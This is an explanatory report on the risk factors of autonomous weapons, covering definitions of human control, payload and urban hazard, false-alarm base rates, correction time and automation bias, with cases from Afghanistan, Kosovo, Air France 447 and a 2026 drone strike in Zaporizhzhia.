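# Risk factors for autonomous weapons: hazard, time to correct, complexity, hacking and learned behaviour

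## Autonomous weapons, their failures and the meaning of risk

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets that no person has individually chosen. People still build it, write the criteria by which it recognises a target, and decide when and where to release it, but they leave it to determine whether a particular radar, vehicle or person is a target. Its sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile that people defined beforehand, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

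Official definitions of autonomous weapons are similar. The policy that the US Department of Defense revised in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this definition differs from the 2012 version only by one dropped word. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same language and adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

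Definitions of autonomous weapons use similar wording but have not settled which weapons count. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, found no settled international definition. Ten years later, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still finds no agreement on what the term means. The UNIDIR paper also points to a gap in these definitions. If software gives the targeting advice and plans the strike before launch, an error in that advice may lead to a mistaken strike even if the weapon itself is ordinary. Journalists have reported that Israel uses two such systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate and rank targets for a person to approve, which would keep them outside the definitions. The Israeli military disputes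 this description and says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

### Three kinds of human control

Weapons differ widely in what a person can still do after activating them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre distinguishes semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous operation.

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task and then waits for a person to approve the next step. Scharre's example is the HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars. Nobody steers it after launch, but it counts as semi-autonomous because the operator approves the attack by launching it. The missile flies for only about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so to use it well the operator must fire it at a known or likely radar. If one missile goes astray, the operator can decline to fire another.

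A supervised weapon proceeds unless a person stops it. At least 30 countries own defensive systems with a supervised mode, because rockets and missiles can arrive too fast and in too great a number for a crew to approve each shot. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles approaching a ship. C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets and mortars, uses very similar hardware but keeps a person in the decision to fire.

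A weapon is fully autonomous when no person can see what it is doing and intervene in time to change the outcome. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for radars, and dives into one when it finds it. Its operators know roughly where enemy radars may be, but not which one the Harpy will hit.

Military writers describe the same three arrangements as a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", though Outlook India cautions that these are not agreed legal categories. The US definition explicitly includes supervised weapons, so a missile defence system in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under US policy even when an officer is supervising it.

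An autonomous system is supervised only if a person can in practice watch it and intervene in time, so having a stop button is not enough. Scharre illustrates this with a household thermostat, which is fully autonomous while the owner is away but supervised if the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone.

### Why a simple mine can be fully autonomous

None of this depends on how intelligent the machine is. In a talk to UN delegates published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), Scharre treated the relationship between human and machine, the machine's intelligence and the task it performs as separate dimensions. For example, a toaster and a land mine are both very simple automatic devices, but they perform completely different tasks.

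A mine is fully autonomous by the test of control, because nobody watches it or can call it off once someone has armed it and walked away. Yet its whole decision procedure may be a trigger that responds to weight. By contrast, a sophisticated image-recognition system may stop for a person's approval before every shot. Skill at a task does not require general intelligence either. Scharre told the delegates that the chess computer Deep Blue played on its own without being self-aware.

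Risk also depends on how difficult the weapon's task is. Homing in on a radar that broadcasts its own position is a narrow problem. Telling fighters from residents in a town is hard enough that Scharre expected autonomous weapons to arrive first where there were few or no civilians: undersea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Calling a weapon "AI-enabled" or "autonomous" therefore gives little idea of how dangerous it is without knowing which task the machine performs, where, and who can stop it.

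### Failure and unintended engagement

Scharre defines a failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intended, whatever the cause. UNIDIR adopts a longer definition from the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons. It lists causes such as human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes and unanticipated situations, as well as enemy actions such as jamming, cyber attack, decoys and spoofing (sending a system false data that it treats as real).

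UNIDIR points out that a system can keep functioning after a failure, but in a very altered way. With a weapon, this is the kind of failure to worry about. A radar-hunting drone that crashes on take-off attacks nobody, but one that misreads friendly radars as hostile and keeps hunting may do a great deal of damage.

When such a failure leads to an attack, the US Department of Defense calls the attack an "unintended engagement", meaning a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The term also includes excessive collateral damage, which is harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. UNIDIR prefers the word "accident", which it uses only for failures that harm people.

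Scharre names three dangers of an unintended engagement: civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces (fratricide) and unintended escalation. Escalation can happen even when the targeting software makes no mistake. For example, a state might send an armed, fully autonomous drone to patrol a border region during a crisis. The drone correctly identifies an enemy radar and destroys it, although no commander wanted to open fire. In Scharre's terms this is still a failure, because the drone did not behave as its operators intended, and the attack might start a war.

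However, defining failure by intention leaves out deliberate atrocities, which people commit with whatever weapons they have. A weapon that kills civilians because its commander sent it to kill civilians has not failed under this definition. Failure and risk here cover accidents, deception and misjudgement, so a low failure rate is no evidence that a weapon's users behave lawfully.

### What risk means, and what Scharre set out to show

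Scharre separates risk into the probability of failure and its consequence. The probability of failure is the likelihood that the system will behave contrary to its operator's intentions in a particular environment. The consequence, which he calls damage potential, is the damage the system could do there before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. Both depend on the environment, so the same weapon can pose a much greater risk over a city than at sea.

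The separation also explains why Scharre accepts that machines may make fewer mistakes than people at some targeting tasks but rejects the conclusion that they are therefore safer. A human error tends to be one person's error, while a software flaw is present in every copy. A fleet of weapons that fails less often than human crews could still cause a catastrophe when it fails.

Scharre published the report in February 2016 for defence professionals, as part of a CNAS project on the ethics of autonomy. He asks how the risk of using autonomous weapons differs from the risk of using other weapons. Because all weapons are dangerous and human crews also make mistakes, he compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous weapons that do the same job. He leaves law and morality aside. Much of the diplomatic debate concerns "meaningful" human control, which raises questions of responsibility and accountability,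 but Scharre asks only what makes control effective.

He also assumes that the weapon can perform its basic functions under most operating conditions, including attacking in a manner consistent with the laws of war. He calls this assumption contestable and defends it only for limited situations, such as undersea or against military vehicles where no civilians are present, with tight limits on how long and how far the weapon may travel. The assumption strengthens his argument because the risks he describes do not depend on the familiar objection that machines cannot tell a soldier from a bystander, so even supporters of these weapons have to address them. It also means that he describes only the minimum risk, since a weapon that could not do its basic job under normal conditions would make further errors that he does not count.

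On his account, effective control requires that the operator can predict how the system will behave in its intended environment, including the conditions under which it will fail, and can take corrective action when it does. Prediction lets the operator keep the weapon out of situations it cannot handle, and corrective action limits the damage when a prediction is wrong. Each ability can partly make up for a lack of the other, so problems arise when both are missing. A simple weapon that nobody can recall may be acceptable if its users know exactly what it will do, and a less predictable one may be tolerable if someone can switch it off at once.

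Scharre's report discusses five influences on risk, though it does not number them. The inherent hazard of the weapon is the harm it could cause by doing its task wrongly, given its payload, its targets and where it operates. The time to corrective action is the time from the start of a failure until human intervention takes effect. These two mainly determine the consequences of a failure. The other three mainly affect the probability of failure. They are the complexity of the system, hacking or deception by adversaries, and behaviour learned from data.

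They also make that probability hard to estimate. Scharre warns against calling complex systems simply "unpredictable", because they may behave predictably and safely under most conditions. But their operators can't be confident where those conditions end. An estimate from tests holds for the situations the testers thought to try, and an enemy will look for others.

The division between consequence and probability is rough. An attacker who finds a flaw shared by a whole fleet raises both the probability of failure and its consequences, and one who locks operators out of their own controls lengthens the time to correct. A crowded street increases the harm a mistake can do and may also make a mistake more likely by confusing the sensors.

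### Which weapons select their own targets today

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", and UNIDIR wrote that militaries had deployed few, if any. Scharre's report does describe exceptions, such as the Harpy and the supervised defences of about 30 countries. These weapons had narrow uses: they were built to attack radars or incoming missiles and vehicles.

The war in Ukraine has added to the exceptions, though by less than the headlines suggest. With most of the AI-equipped drones there, an operator finds and designates a target, and the software takes over for the last seconds of flight, so the drone can still strike after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both armies use it routinely. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used above. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful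 strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology.

According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Russia reportedly fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who took recovered examples apart found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and variants from late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control. This is good evidence that nobody could have intervened in the later variants' flights, but weaker evidence that a drone selected its own target in any particular attack, since the hardware shows only that it could have.

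The better-documented case is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. Russian operators launched about half a dozen small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones could film the ground but had no antenna through which a pilot could steer them. Two of the wrecks contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a consumer computer that sells for as little as $249. It was unencrypted, so investigators could read the code that specified what the drone was to attack. According to the Hindustan Times's account of the findings, the software most likely picked out the station's propane tanks. The drone missed them, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of civilian deaths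 from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

How autonomous the drone was depends on what counts as its target. Salon describes a more limited form of autonomy, in which people chose the petrol station and the software chose the aim point. Hindustan Times describes operators who sent the drone to an area and left it to find something that matched a category. If the target is the object the drone flies at, no person individually chose it, so the weapon fits the definition, though it is a borderline case. The evidence also comes largely from the Ukrainian side. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes it to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. The deaths followed from a miss, so they do not show that the software mistook one kind of object for another.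 But the strike does undercut Scharre's 2015 expectation that such weapons would appear first where civilians were scarce.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the US defense department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same article reports that targeting doctrine approved in April leaves open the possibility that the speed of future warfare will require completely autonomous systems.

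Nobody has reliable numbers. Salon estimates that a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used in Ukraine had any kind of AI targeting or guidance, and those that select their own targets must be fewer still. They are hardly possible to count from the outside, because a drone with last-mile autonomy can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. The two differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators could establish this difference only because a readable computer survived the explosion.

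## Inherent hazard of payload, target and operating environment

Two weapons that run the same software and make the same mistake equally often can differ greatly in the harm they do, depending on their payload, the kind of target they attack and where they operate. Scharre explains this inherent hazard with civilian machines. A self-driving car is more hazardous than a toaster because a fault may kill someone rather than burn the bread, but the same car is much less hazardous on a closed track than on a street full of pedestrians.

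Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, borrow a scheme from the UN's climate panel in which "hazard" covers only the source of harm, such as the payload. Civilians near the target count as "exposure", and whatever makes them easier to hurt, such as a disability or having no means to leave, counts as "vulnerability". Scharre's broader use of "hazard" is simpler, but it obscures that a commander can change the exposure completely by sending the same weapon somewhere else.

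### Payload

Scharre contrasts an autonomous weapon carrying 2,000-pound bombs with one armed with a taser. If both make the same recognition error and select the wrong person, the taser injures that person and in rare cases kills them. The bomb kills that person and others nearby, and may bring down the building they are in. Blanchard and colleagues make a similar comparison between a cluster munition, which scatters many small bombs over an area, and munitions with a smaller blast radius.

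The larger a weapon's payload, the more its hazard depends on where it is used. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, gives the example of the "Mother of All Bombs", a huge bomb that the US military dropped in Afghanistan in 2017 where it expected no civilians to be present. Dropping the same bomb on a crowded city would be far more dangerous to civilians.

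However, a smaller payload mainly protects bystanders and does little for a person whom the weapon has wrongly selected. CNA analysed civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan and found that about half resulted from misidentification, where the forces hit what they aimed at but had mistaken civilians for fighters.

Two of CNA's cases from February 2010 show the difference. In the first, a sniper killed one person, a local farmer who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. Nine days later, in Uruzgan province, American helicopters fired missiles at three vehicles that the forces involved had wrongly judged to be an imminent threat, causing 23 civilian casualties.

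Autonomy makes it harder to choose a payload, because planners have to select the warhead before anyone knows exactly what it will hit. When a person picks a specific target, planners can match the warhead to that target and to whatever is near it.

### Target type

All else being equal, Scharre considers a weapon that attacks people more hazardous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars. A weapon built to find people hits a person when it makes a mistake, whereas one built to find tanks or radars will often hit another military object, such as a decoy, a wreck or a friendly vehicle. This is because an air-defence radar broadcasts a distinctive signal, and a tank has a shape and weight that few civilian vehicles share.

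Fighters and civilians also have the same shape and body heat. They differ in clothing, behaviour and intention, and a sensor cannot register intention. Trained soldiers struggle to tell them apart too. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Attackers had fired on the soldiers every day for the previous week, and one of the people on the ridge seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The soldiers' commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles. The soldiers had taken them for men because they were carrying the grass in their headscarves.

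Anti-personnel mines are an extreme case because their target profile is only pressure on a trigger. According to UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025), the Landmine Monitor recorded 6,279 casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war in 2024, and 90% of them were civilians. These figures fit Scharre's ranking but do not prove it, because they combine anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines and unexploded munitions, and because many of these devices stay in the ground long after the soldiers have left.

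A target category protects civilians only if civilians do not use the things in it. "Armoured vehicle" is a fairly safe category, but "vehicle" is not, since the civilian convoy in Uruzgan consisted of two SUVs and a pickup truck. Broad categories also endanger friendly troops. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft made at least eight attacks on what its pilot described as pickup trucks. The vehicles belonged to US Marines, at least ten of whom died from American fire.

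Fixed objects pose the same problem. The propane tanks that were probably the drone's target at Zaporizhzhia stood at a petrol station in a city.

Scharre's ranking is about danger to civilians. It does not apply to the risk of escalation, because destroying a radar during a border crisis might also start a war.

### From open sea to dense city

The open sea, especially below the surface, is the easiest environment for an autonomous weapon. CNA agrees with Scharre that civilians are rare under water. There are merchant ships and fishing boats on the surface, but still far fewer civilian objects than on land.

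A desert has few civilians but may contain friendly troops. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iraqi units usually stayed away from civilian areas, and their uniforms and equipment made them easier to recognise than the fighters in Afghanistan. Even so, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties CNA counted (17%).

An error does more harm in a city because more people are within reach. Suppose a warhead kills everyone within 10 metres. In a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, spread evenly, it would kill about three people. A warhead with a lethal radius of 50 metres would kill about 79, because the area grows with the square of the radius. In a desert with one person per square kilometre, the larger warhead would kill on average fewer than one person per hundred strikes. These figures show only rough proportions, because real crowds are uneven, and walls shield some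 people and collapse on others.

Casualty counts show a similar contrast. Action on Armed Violence (2026), a British charity, recorded 49,814 people killed or injured by explosive weapons in 2025, of whom 45,362 were civilians. Civilians made up 96% of the casualties in populated areas and 31% elsewhere. *90 percent of victims of explosive weapons in cities are civilians* (Airwars, 2021) reports a similar gap in an earlier ten-year survey by the same charity, with 91% in cities and 25% in less populated areas.

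Action on Armed Violence bases its counts on English-language media and does not claim to capture every incident, according to its *Explosive Violence Monitor 2024*. Reporters probably notice civilians killed in a city more often than soldiers killed in a trench, which would inflate the civilian share. Totals also vary with the method. The charity recorded 17,614 civilian deaths in 2025, while Humanity & Inclusion, an aid organisation, cites a count of more than 22,600 by the Explosive Weapons Monitor.

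More importantly, these figures cover weapons of all kinds and include some attacks that were meant to kill civilians. They are good evidence of who gets hurt when explosives go off in a city, but not of how often an autonomous weapon would choose the wrong target there.

### Why cities also cause more errors

A city also makes errors more frequent. Streets are full of what engineers call "clutter", which is everything in a sensor's view that is not the target. Buildings and trees hide parts of a vehicle. In radar images, echoes from the top of a tall building can appear on the street in front of it, an effect called layover. Walls block or reflect satellite-navigation and radio signals, so a weapon's estimate of its own position may be less certain.

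Civilian and military objects are also close together, sometimes because fighters put them there deliberately. In 2003, Iraqi forces placed equipment at protected sites and misused the Red Crescent emblem, and some fought without uniforms. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of research on recognising targets in radar images, lists requirements for such systems that include reliable classification in cluttered scenes and stable performance when objects are partly hidden or distorted by layover.

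An experiment in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives an idea of how far accuracy can fall. Shaya trained a network to identify 40 models of civilian car, van, bus, truck and special vehicle in radar images, using 19,584 images taken on sandstone and bare soil. Shaya then tested it on 77,791 images from urban, factory and woodland scenes, and averaged the results of three runs.

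The network was right 96.8% of the time on images from the training scenes that had been held back from training. Its accuracy fell to 22.8% on the new scenes, and to 22.2% in the urban scene. Guessing would have scored 2.5%, so the network had learned something useful.

To find out how much the surroundings contributed to the drop in accuracy, Shaya blanked out everything outside a square around each vehicle and repeated the training and testing. Accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. Some ground also remained visible, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle only about 45.

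This is an imperfect measurement of how cities affect accuracy. Accuracy was lowest in the woodland scene, at 20.0%, even though only 11 of the 40 vehicle models appeared there. Much of the fall may therefore come from distribution shift, the difference between the training data and the conditions in use, and a network trained on city images might do much better in a city. The task also differed from a weapon's. The network had to distinguish between models of van, which a weapon that only needs to tell tanks from civilian traffic would not have to do. But every test image contained exactly one vehicle that somebody had already located, and a weapon would first have to find it.

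Finding objects is difficult too. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that none of the models could have seen. The footage, filmed by drones and ground cameras in France and Norway, shows people and vehicles, sometimes in snow or rain or partly hidden by trees. The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding the objects while avoiding false detections. A perfect detector scores 100%, and the best one tested approached 30%. All of them struggled with small objects seen from the air.

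The footage was not urban. The models had learned from civilian images, so military training data should improve the results, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. But the test was easier than a weapon's task in one respect, because it put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class, so a detector never had to decide whether a vehicle was military.

### Rare targets and false alarms

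Even if an autonomous weapon recognised targets equally well everywhere, it would attack the wrong thing more often in a city, because the base rate (the proportion of objects that are targets) is low there.

Suppose a hypothetical weapon attacks everything its recogniser flags. With illustrative error rates, the recogniser flags 95% of true targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. The weapon examines 10,000 objects. On a battlefield where half of them are targets, it flags 4,750 of the 5,000 targets and 100 of the 5,000 other objects, so about 98% of its attacks are on true targets. In a city where one object in 100 is a target, it flags 95 of the 100 targets and 198 of the 9,900 other objects, so only about 32% of its attacks are on true targets.

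The general formula is:

share of correct alarms = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-flag rate and p is the base rate. The last row of the table accounts for clutter by assuming that in the city the recogniser detects only 80% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects.

| Illustrative setting | True targets in 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
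|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield, half the objects are targets | 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| City, one object in 100 is a target | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Same city, recogniser weakened by clutter | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Improving detection hardly helps, because even if the recogniser in the second row found every target, only 34% of its alarms would be correct. To get back to 98%, its false-flag rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 0.02%. A developer who reports only that a system "finds 95% of targets" has therefore left out the false-flag rate, which matters most in a city. Trials on a range where half the vehicles are targets would make the same system look far safer than it would be in a street.

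A second sensor could help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If the weapon attacked only when two such recognisers agreed, the false-flag rate would drop to 0.04% and about 96% of alarms in the city would be correct, although the weapon would miss more real targets. But errors are often related. For example, a wall that hides half a bus from a camera may hide the same half from a radar.

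Commanders can also raise the base rate by choosing where and when to use the weapon, as operators of the HARM anti-radar missile do. But the base rate can change without warning. If the residents of a town flee along a road that only military vehicles used the day before, a much smaller share of the alarms on that road will be correct, even though the software has not changed.

### Could precise autonomous weapons reduce the harm?

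Human soldiers also have to find rare targets among many civilians, and they make mistakes. Some supporters of autonomous weapons therefore expect them to make war more humane. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls for a ban were premature.

The argument is mainly about judgement and aim. The soldiers in Kunar expected an attack and thought they saw one. A machine does not fear for its life, so it could wait longer before firing and might avoid some of the misidentifications that led to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. A weapon that hits its target precisely can also carry a smaller warhead, which spares bystanders.

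The argument about aim holds for weapons that miss their targets. A more accurate drone would not have hit the apartment building at Zaporizhzhia, though an explosion among the propane tanks might not have killed fewer people. But accurate aim does not correct a wrong choice of target. If the software has classified a delivery van as a military truck, better guidance makes the driver's death more likely.

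Experience with armed drones, whose attacks admirers called "surgical", should also make people cautious about claims of precision. CNA reports a study of Afghanistan in which the rate of civilian-casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, even though drones carry high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage. CNA attributes the higher rate to the way forces used the drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. Forces had also adopted inadequate targeting procedures because they trusted the drones' precision.

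The finding shows that a precise weapon can come with a higher rate of civilian harm. But it applies to one period of one war, and people piloted those drones remotely, so it does not show that autonomous weapons would do worse.

The Uruzgan attack is evidence for both sides. A drone had filmed the vehicles for about three and a half hours, and analysts studying the video had told the drone's crew that children were present. The ground forces deciding whether to attack never learned this. Software that took the analysts' finding directly into account might have prevented the attack. But the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which women in Afghanistan typically wear. An autonomous weapon would have stopped only if its designers had thought of such a cue, or if it had learned the cue from data.

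NATO-led forces in Afghanistan later reduced the civilian casualties they caused without handing the decision to attack to machines. From 2009 they spent more time learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and they planned operations to rely less on artillery and bombs. CNA found no sign that these changes made the missions less effective or the troops less safe. It also suggests that machine learning could improve the analysis of civilian activity and pre-strike estimates of collateral damage.

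The main weakness of the precision argument is that better sensors, better recognition and smaller warheads can all go into a semi-autonomous weapon, so they are not in themselves reasons to remove human approval. Supporters must also argue that human approval makes the results worse, or that there is no time or no radio link for it. Lack of time is a convincing reason when a supersonic missile is approaching a ship, but much less so when the target is a parked truck in a city, where waiting is often possible.

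Past urban warfare gives little reason to expect technology to offset the danger of fighting in cities. CNA reports that American forces applied the lessons of Afghanistan from the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Even so, an estimated 9,000 civilians died in the campaign to retake Mosul in 2016 and 2017, according to Airwars, and the fighting destroyed up to 80% of the buildings in the city centre. The death toll does not separate civilians killed by the American-led coalition from those killed by Islamic State, so it cannot be used to judge how well the coalition's precautions worked.

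The charity's casualty counts suggest something similar. Improvised bombs caused more than half of the civilian casualties in its ten-year survey but only 4% in 2025, when manufactured weapons caused the rest. But civilians made up more than 90% of casualties in populated areas in both counts. This is only weak evidence about precision, because "manufactured" includes unguided shells as well as guided missiles, but it does show that replacing improvised bombs with manufactured weapons did not make attacks in populated areas safe for civilians.

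CNA recommends that states first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to distinguish, and compare the weapons' rate of mistaken attacks with that of other weapons. If autonomous weapons had a lower rate, using them might count as one of the precautions that the law of war requires. For a city, the fair comparison would be with a semi-autonomous weapon that has the same sensors and warhead and operates in the same streets. The war in Ukraine has not yet provided such a comparison.

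## Time to corrective action

A weapon's inherent hazard limits how much harm a single mistaken attack can do, but a failing weapon may keep attacking until a human intervention takes effect. Scharre therefore treats the time to corrective action, measured from the start of the failure until the intervention takes effect, as a key element of risk.

The delay before corrective action is the total time an operator takes to complete several steps in order, and different things slow down each step.

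### The steps of a correction

Scharre mentions two sources of delay under human supervision: slow communications, and the time a person needs to understand that the system is failing and work out what to do. The delay can be divided more finely into six steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What makes it take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The failure produces a sign that someone could see | No camera on the target, or a display that shows a wrong label with high confidence |
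| Noticing | The operator registers the sign | Fatigue, too many screens, trust in the machine |
| Diagnosis | The operator works out what is wrong | A complex system, contradictory instruments |
| Decision | The operator chooses a response | Doubt about overruling the machine, the need to ask a superior |
| Command | The order reaches the weapon | Satellite delay, jamming, awkward controls |
| Effect | The weapon changes its behaviour | A missile already in flight that nobody can recall |

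The total delay is the sum of the six, and if any one of them never finishes, no correction happens. A radio link that delivers commands in a tenth of a second does not help if the operator has not noticed a problem.

People can't correct a failure until they notice it. When software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it usually registers no error, so people may not discover the mistake until the bus has been hit. Scharre accepts that even people who approve or supervise every attack may learn of a failure only after it has happened. By then, they can only prevent further wrong attacks.

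The type of human control determines what the weapon does during these steps. In semi-autonomous operation, it waits for approval. The operator can take a minute to study a doubtful target and can correct the machine by withholding approval, without having to send a command. This protection ends at launch if the missile cannot be recalled. In supervised operation, the weapon keeps firing while the operator notices the failure, diagnoses it and decides what to do. In fully autonomous operation, no command can arrive in time, and the failure lasts until the weapon hits something, runs out of ammunition or returns to base. For the Harpy, this can take more than two and a half hours. Scharre estimates that a reusable radar-hunting drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles, and its operators could correct it only before its next mission.

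### Nine seconds over Kosovo

On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, two American F-15E fighters were sent to attack a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One of them launched an AGM-130, a guided weapon that an officer in the aircraft steers remotely using its infrared camera. The weapon flew towards coordinates that a command centre had supplied. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer said "I'm ditching in this field" and steered the weapon into open ground several hundred metres away. The crew's recording, reviewed after the flight, clearly showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

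Noticing, diagnosis and decision therefore took about nine seconds in total, and the command took effect in less than three. Conditions were nearly ideal. The officer had only one weapon to watch, was already steering it, had an empty field nearby, and needed no technical knowledge to recognise a steeple. Even so, the error had been invisible for most of the flight, and if the picture had cleared ten seconds later, the officer could not have corrected it in time.

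The story comes from Pietrucha's *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015), and Scharre quotes it. It is one success, told by an air force officer who was arguing for crewed aircraft, so it does not show how often crews notice too late. Scharre's reply in War on the Rocks, *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, objected to the expectation that unmanned aircraft would be "fully autonomous". The Kosovo case fits either view. The AGM-130 had nobody aboard, and the church was saved because a person had a working video link and was free to divert the weapon.

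### Air France 447

Noticing a problem quickly is not enough to correct it. On 1 June 2009, four hours into a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice disabled the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus. The autopilot disengaged, so the pilots had to fly by hand. Within 11 seconds they recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was at its normal height and speed, and Scharre stresses that there was no emergency at that point.

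The pilots then made a series of errors that put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. They kept misreading the instruments and never understood what the aircraft was doing. It hit the Atlantic about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

In terms of the six steps, the pilots noticed the problem at once but got stuck at diagnosis. Scharre partly blames a poor interface and automated processes that the pilots could not follow, and thinks a simpler aircraft would probably not have confused them as it did. The case also shows that intervening can make a problem worse. An operator who misunderstands a weapon's fault may switch off the part that still works, or shut down a base's defences during a real attack.

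### How quickly people take over

The best measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves but signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

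In an analysis of 520 takeover cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution is usually skewed to the right, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. A designer who allows only for the average driver therefore gives slower drivers too little time.

Response time depends on the situation as well as the person. In one of the reviewed experiments, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Drivers take about the same time to put their hands back on the wheel in different situations. The variation comes mostly from the time they take to understand the scene, which corresponds to diagnosis and decision.

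More warning helps drivers only up to a point. Those who get very little time react fast but badly, often overreacting. If the warning comes very early, they may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues conclude that results get worse again when drivers have more time than they need.

These figures are probably too optimistic for weapons. An alarm alerted the drivers, so the figures leave out the time it takes for a problem to become visible and most of the time it takes to notice it. A weapon that has misidentified its target gives no alarm, because it has not detected an error. The measurements also stop at the driver's first input, whether or not it was the right one. By that standard, the pilots of Air France 447 took over promptly, even though their inputs stalled the aircraft.

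### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can prevent corrective action because an operator who trusts the label on the screen has no reason to look for a mistake.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

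Participants changed their answers after 23% of suggestions. Having some background in AI seems to make people more trusting of its advice than having the least or the most. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 25% for people with some background, 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. People who did better in practice relied less on the AI. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, while those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25% of the time.

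Switching is only a rough measure of bias, since following correct advice is sensible. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied people more like real operators. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

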